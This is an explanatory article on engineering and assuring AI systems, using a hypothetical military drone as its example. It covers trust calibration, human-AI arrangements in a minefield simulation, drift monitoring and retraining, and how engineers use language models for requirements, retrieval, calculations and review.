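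The article defines trust as users' confidence that a system will behave reliably, even in conditions that its developers did not anticipate. People leave a capable system unused if they trust it too little, and stop checking it if they trust it too much. In a 2016 experiment cited in the article, people in a simulated emergency followed an unreliable robot past clearly marked exits. Users' trust is therefore poor evidence that a system is trustworthy. Engineers have to specify, measure and demonstrate trustworthiness, and then help users match their trust to the evidence. The drone, for example, might be required to hand control to the operator when it leaves its operating envelope. The evidence would be test records showing that it does so and that operators take over in time.

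Aditya Singh and Szajnfarber used the minefield simulation to compare 21 ways of combining people and AI, pairing seven ways to decide whether a road is clear with three ways to choose a route. They ran 5,000 simulations for each environment. They used larger maps to test endurance, because they assumed that people become slightly less accurate and more willing to defer to the AI with every decision. They used maps with a single type of terrain to test the response to a new environment. The table shows six of the seven ways to classify a road.

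| Who classifies the road | On larger maps | When the terrain changes |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | Hits more mines | Among the steadiest |
| AI alone | Steady | Generally unsteady |
| Human on some terrains, AI on others | Fairly steady | Highly variable |
| AI, with a human who approves or redoes the work | Hits more mines | Among the most sensitive |
| Human, who passes uncertain cases to AI | Less affected | Among the steadiest |
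| AI, which passes uncertain cases to a human | Less affected | Among the most sensitive |

The arrangement with a human approver (fourth row) did badly on both tests, which suggests that adding an approver does not necessarily make a system safe. The order of work also mattered, since a human who called on the AI when unsure coped better with new terrain than an AI that called on a human. No arrangement was both fastest and safest everywhere. Designers who know the environment can choose an arrangement suited to it, while those who don't may prefer one that performs steadily across environments.

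The numbers themselves are weaker evidence, because Singh and Szajnfarber chose the accuracy ranges and the rate of fatigue. Given those choices, it is unsurprising that people tired on large maps and the AI did not. They also assumed that the AI's confidence always equaled its accuracy and that a human was always available. Real models often report high confidence in wrong answers, which would hurt any arrangement that relies on the AI to ask for help. Human helpers can also be in short supply. Singh and Szajnfarber cite a power outage in San Francisco that stalled many robotaxis run by Waymo, which has fewer remote helpers than cars.

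### When to re-engineer it

After delivery, the main danger is drift, a change in a model's input data or operating conditions. Singh and Szajnfarber advise engineers to identify beforehand which conditions might shift and which shifts should trigger a new test. Terrain is easy to monitor, but a slow change in what enemy trucks look like is much harder to track. Singh and Szajnfarber consider the methods for detecting such shifts immature.

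Transfer distance is one candidate, since operators can recalculate it as new data arrive. The 2021 paper by Cody and colleagues also shows how it can mislead. In it, a model recognized damage in a hydraulic actuator with 98% accuracy, but did barely better than guessing after technicians took the actuator apart and rebuilt it. Data from the healthy machine had shifted by a Hellinger distance of only 0.22, while data from the damaged machine had shifted by 0.54. Machines in the field mostly produce healthy data, so a monitor would have detected the smaller shift and missed the larger, more important one. The estimate also took at least 300 to 350 samples to stabilize.

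People can supply another signal. In the same issue of INCOSE's magazine, Jimmie McEver of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory describes a hypothetical AI system that ranks repairs for a fleet of vehicles. The system logs every case in which a manager overrules it, because a pattern of overrides may show where the model's assumptions no longer hold. When the model's confidence falls below a threshold, the manager moves from monitoring its choices to approving each one. McEver wants organizations to rehearse that switch. Logging overrides takes little effort and does not require the correct answer for every case.

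When a monitor raises an alarm, engineers can retrain the model, or operators can keep the drone out of the conditions that triggered the alarm. Operators can also change who makes which decisions, which Singh and Szajnfarber expect to be far easier than changing the model. Sometimes engineers can alter the equipment instead. Cody and colleagues suggest redesigning the rebuild procedure so that the actuator's data change less.

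If the team does retrain, collecting only the missing cases may fail. In the digit experiments, Cody and colleagues found that further training on images with new pairs alone brought no improvement, and mixing such images into a random sample made the results worse. Adding images from the broader regions of the data where the gaps lay helped. For the drone, that suggests collecting a range of night scenes, not just the few that it got wrong. The retrained classifier is a new function, so the old acceptance results no longer apply to it.

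None of these sources gives a general threshold for when to re-engineer. Szajnfarber, McDermott and Sitterle list tools for making that judgment as a research need. Until such tools exist, a program has to set its own thresholds, preferably before delivery, when nobody is under pressure to keep the system running.

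## Using AI to do systems engineering work

The engineers who build and test the drone can also use AI for their own requirements, models and calculations. They have to choose a suitable task, give the tool reliable material, decide who reviews its output, and sometimes change how they work to fit the tool. Most of the evidence comes from demonstrations and small pilots, and findings about what AI models cannot do go out of date quickly.

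### Choosing the task

In INCOSE's June 2026 magazine, Szajnfarber, McDermott and Sitterle report that AI has been useful for analyzing large data sets, building or translating system models, helping people navigate complex data, and checking work such as requirements. It did worse when researchers asked it to write requirements, propose designs or describe how people would operate a system. The drafts often lacked context, and fixing them took more expertise.

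Checking a requirement is easier than writing one. For example, a tool can point out that "the drone shall land safely in strong wind" has no number for "strong". To supply the number, someone has to know where the army will fly the drone and what a sturdier airframe would cost, and the answer may not be in any document.

Wach, Salado and Philipbar report that Topcu and colleagues, in *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025), found that language models produced documents that looked like expert work but contained beginners' mistakes. The models set requirements too early, specified too much and gave unsupported numbers.

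The key points in SERC's 2025 report, which Google's Gemini helped write, are more optimistic and state that generative AI speeds up work on requirements and architecture. Both accounts could be accurate, because AI can quickly produce a first draft that still needs days of repair. The time to an approved document is therefore a better measure than the time to a draft. Szajnfarber and her colleagues expect AI to change requirements writing soon, as more examples become available for training.

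One of the clearest early results came from data analysis. In 2020, Austin Ruth of the Georgia Tech Research Institute presented ATLAS, a platform for analyzing military test data. According to SERC's report on that year's workshop, ATLAS cut the time needed to analyze one flight-test mission from 2.5 hours to 24 minutes.

The figure comes from initial testing on a single mission, and SERC does not say how accurate the faster analysis was. ATLAS also ran parts of the job in parallel, so some of the time saved probably came from parallel processing rather than AI. If an engineer then spent two hours checking the results, the total time saved would fall to six minutes.

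In 2025, Edward Bauer of the Armaments Center said that machine learning had cut an analysis of defenses against drones from months of modeling to days. SERC's summary does not include the number of cases or an error rate.

The same report describes a pilot in which Erin Smith Crabb of Leidos and her team tested models including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet on state machine diagrams, which show the states a system can be in and what moves it from one to another. The models had to turn each image into simple logical statements, with no other context. Engineers found the statements useful, and Claude's came closer to what they expected. But the models struggled with decision points and sometimes with the direction of a transition. A model that reversed an arrow from "low battery" to "landing", for example, would misdescribe how the system behaves. SERC gives no scores or sample size. Newer models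 have since replaced those in the pilot, so a team should repeat the test on its own diagrams before relying on these results.

### Grounding the model

A language model has no access to the drone's current requirements unless someone supplies them. The usual way to do this is retrieval-augmented generation. Software splits the project's documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers representing its meaning. When an engineer asks about the maximum wind speed for landing, the software converts the question the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and gives them to the model along with the question. The engineer can then check the answer against the passages.

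This method is only as good as its document collection. In INCOSE's magazine, Madachy, O'Leary, McDermott and Bank advise teams to maintain the collection as an engineering asset and rebuild the index whenever a source changes. Otherwise the model may give an outdated wind limit and cite a real document for it.

Searching by similar wording also works poorly for some questions. If an engineer asks which requirements a new battery would affect, the relevant ones may mention flight time or weight but not batteries. An ontology, which is a formal vocabulary that defines the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate, helps with such questions. It might specify that a battery powers a motor and that a requirement constrains a component. Software can use these relations to link the project's records and follow the links from the battery to the flight-time requirement. At the 2025 workshop,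 Kristen Jaskie of Prime Solutions Group presented such a system, which also provides links back to the sources.

Ontologies take a lot of work to build. Kambhampaty, Fischer and Mavris, also writing in INCOSE's magazine, explain that experts have to extend the vocabulary whenever a project adds a new simulation tool or type of material.

Extra domain material does not always improve a model. Wach, Salado and Philipbar describe a 2025 comparison on SysEngBench, a set of 1,144 multiple-choice questions about systems engineering. Unmodified GPT-4o scored higher than versions with further training on the modeling language SysML v2, including one that also used retrieval. The test covered general knowledge of the field, so it does not show that retrieval fails on questions about a particular project. Still, the result gives teams a reason to compare a customized tool with the unmodified model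 before paying for the customization.

An AI tool sometimes lacks a rule that everyone in the office takes for granted. Danny O'Leary and Allison Ledford built a tool that recommends whether two data labels, perhaps one from an email and one from a database, refer to the same thing. At first it kept labels apart if they came from different kinds of source, and it recovered none of 12 true matches. After the researchers added to the prompts and review logic that such labels can match, it recovered 10 of 12. The data were synthetic, and the 95% confidence interval for the recovery rate is 55% to 95%. The result covers only true matches, so it does not show whether the new rule also led to more false ones.

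### Passing calculations to verified tools

Ray Madachy of the Naval Postgraduate School argues in INCOSE's magazine that language models should not do engineering calculations themselves. In his pattern, the model turns a request into a set of inputs, fills gaps with stated assumptions, and shows the inputs to the user. It then sends them to a conventional program, which always gives the same answer for the same inputs, and presents the result with a link that lets anyone rerun the calculation.

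His simplest example asks how reliable a ship's power plant with three diesel generators would be over five days. The user gives no failure rate, so the assistant assumes an average of 2,000 hours between failures. The reliability program then calculates:

chance that one generator lasts 120 hours = e^(−120/2,000) = 0.9418

chance that all three fail = (1 − 0.9418)³ = 0.0002

The plant is therefore 99.98% reliable, if the assumptions hold. With 1,000 hours between failures instead of 2,000, the chance of losing all three would be about seven times higher. The formula also assumes that the generators fail independently, but one batch of bad fuel could stop them all. The conventional program does the arithmetic correctly, but an engineer still has to check the inputs and the formula.

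The gap is wider in his cost example. The user gives the numbers of ordinary and difficult requirements for a Navy command system and asks for a realistic profile. The assistant supplies the other 19 of the 21 inputs to an established cost model, which returns 107.9 person-months of work and a cost of $2,157,130. Because the figure is so precise, a reader could easily overlook how much it depends on the assistant's assumptions.

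The output also appears to contain an error, which could recur each time the estimate is repeated. The table that divides the work by phase and activity adds up to about 130 person-months, 20% more than the stated total, while the chart beside it adds up to 107. The error could come from the cost program or from how the assistant presented the program's results.

Madachy presents worked examples but does not compare error rates with and without the pattern. His complaint that models make mistakes in calculations will also matter less as they get better at mathematics. The stronger reason to use a verified tool is that a reviewer can inspect the method and rerun it.

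### Deciding who checks what

Software can check the form of most engineering work, but people still have to judge whether the content is right. For the drone, a team might divide the review like this:

| AI output | Software check | Engineer's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Has a number, a unit and a planned test | Is this what the users need? |
| System model | Follows the grammar of SysML | Does it describe the actual drone? |
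| Reliability estimate | Gives the same result when rerun | Do the inputs and the formula fit? |
| Match between two data labels | Has enough supporting evidence | Do both labels mean the same thing here? |

The 2025 workshop included a hands-on session on the second row. Sebastian Völkl of the software company Dalus had participants watch a language model extract more than 30 requirements from a design document and build a SysML model from them. They then ran the SysML model through a validator that exposed grammatical errors. A validator of this kind would still accept a grammatically correct model that didn't match the intended drone.

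O'Leary and Ledford's matching tool can answer that two labels match, that they differ, or that an analyst should decide. Separate software then applies the project's rules before anyone can approve a match. In tests of a few dozen accepted matches per setup, about 90% to 95% were correct with a cloud-hosted model, which cost less than four cents per decision. About 80% were correct with a model running on local computers. The researchers do not name either model and caution that the confidence intervals overlap.

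Even at 90%, one accepted match in ten would be wrong. For the drone, a false match between "empty weight" and "takeoff weight" could spread an error to every model that uses the figure. Cost also limits how many pairs the language model can check. A thousand labels form 499,500 pairs, which would cost nearly $20,000 at four cents each, so the tool first picks out likely matches with cheaper methods.

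Models are often overconfident, so their stated confidence is a poor guide to which outputs to review. Madachy and his co-authors advise teams to measure accuracy on their own tasks first. They also recommend recording what the engineer asked, what sources the model had, what the team accepted or rejected, and who made the final decision. Without that record, a later reviewer cannot tell whether an engineer decided something or the assistant guessed it.

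### What engineers may stop learning

Daniel Selva of Texas A&M University studies a less visible drawback of having computers compare possible designs: engineers who don't make the comparisons themselves may not learn which tradeoffs matter. They need that knowledge to notice when the computer recommends an absurd design. For example, an optimizer might give a drone a tiny battery because its requirements didn't include the flight home.

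Selva's group measures this learning with tests. In one question, test takers choose which of two designs is more likely to be among the best tradeoffs, which are designs that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. In a 2020 study that Selva reviews in INCOSE's magazine, nine engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory designed groups of satellites with an assistant called Daphne. The engineers and Daphne together found better designs than either did alone, but the engineers scored lower on the test than when they worked without Daphne. In a 2023 study of truss design, more automation also led to better designs and less learning.

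Other results suggest the opposite. In a 2022 study, people who used the satellite assistant more also learned more, although the most motivated participants may have done more of both. In another study that year, the assistant was adapted to each engineer's goals, especially by helping them test their hunches. The engineers learned more but produced worse designs. The short sessions may partly explain this, since most lasted less than an hour and the designs people try in order to understand a problem are often not good ones.

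These were small studies, mostly of tools that predate current language models, so they cannot show how years of work with today's assistants would affect an engineer. They suggest that a team should choose its goal before each task. A junior engineer might predict how a heavier battery will affect the drone before asking the assistant, then explain any difference. An expert facing a deadline could ask for the answer immediately. Telling people to pause and reflect may not be enough, because structured reflection did not reliably improve learning in a 2023 study by Selva's group.

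### Redesigning the workflow

A tool may speed up one task without changing the rest of the job. Wach, Salado and Philipbar describe three tools that show how AI's role in engineering work has widened since 2020.

Houston, which Wach presented at the first workshop, was a requirements adviser that ran inside SysML software. It compared a set of requirements with fixed rules and reported possible gaps, and the engineer decided what to do about them. This added a check to the engineer's job but otherwise changed it little. Anyone could inspect the rules, but people had to write new ones for each new kind of project.

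GenGroves uses several language models to connect modelers with specialists. Suppose an electrical engineer describes a drone's power system in ordinary English. One model drafts the SysML, and a conventional validator checks the grammar. If it finds an error, the system sends the draft back for correction. Another model then turns the finished SysML into plain English for the engineer to confirm. Specialists who can't read SysML can therefore take part in the review.

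In a 2025 test, the translation from SysML to English scored 91.37% on BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a text with that of a reference text. BERTScore does not measure engineering accuracy. A translation that changed "the valve opens at high pressure" to "the valve closes at high pressure" could still score well, even though the error could destroy the machine.

MACQ, still in development in June 2026, assigns regulations, technical questions, schedules and stakeholder coordination to separate AI agents. The agents share information and prepare a joint package for a program's milestone review. Wach and his colleagues say this can reveal risks that no single agent would find, but they give no test results. They admit that the behavior of many interacting agents is hard to predict and audit.

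Kambhampaty, Fischer and Mavris want to automate the connections between engineering models. For example, a drone's aerodynamic model might calculate the drag that a battery model needs to estimate flight time. An AI system would identify each model's inputs and outputs, match them, and write the code to connect them. Engineers could then spend more time checking the combined result. They expect much more of this automation before 2030 because language models have improved at similar software tasks. They note that no standard test exists for this engineering task, so their forecast depends on skills carrying over from software to engineering.

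### How quickly to adopt AI

Wach, Salado and Philipbar warn that defense organizations adopt AI years late, while each generation of the technology lasts less time than the one before. They put the lifespan of expert systems at about 20 years, language models at about five, and groups of cooperating agents at about one. An organization that takes five years to adopt a tool could therefore finish after the tool's successor arrives.

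The trend is less clear than it appears from those numbers. They date the current generation from 2024, so when they wrote in 2026 it had already lasted more than a year and had not ended. They measure the five-year delay for language models from the invention of the underlying design in 2017 to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Most commercial companies also waited for ChatGPT, so that delay does not show that defense was unusually slow. The three also build the kind of multi-agent tools they want organizations to adopt sooner.

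Newer AI systems still use older technologies. Agents run on language models, and many use ontologies like those of earlier expert systems. A team that organizes its data and vocabulary well can keep both when it changes models.

The case for adopting AI slowly is strongest where errors are serious and hard to detect. An engineer can correct a bad meeting summary in a minute, but a wrong safety limit may pass from the requirements into the design and tests, and then into every drone in the field. Wach and his colleagues themselves propose testing agent tools before adoption, in trials modeled on early clinical trials.

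A program can start testing a tool long before relying on it. O'Leary and Ledford suggest running a new tool alongside the existing review on 200 to 500 cases that people have already labeled. They would count a target as met only when the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above it. By that standard, 95 correct matches out of 100 would not meet a 90% target, because the interval starts at about 89%, but 190 out of 200 would. When a better model appears, the team can test it on the same cases within days.
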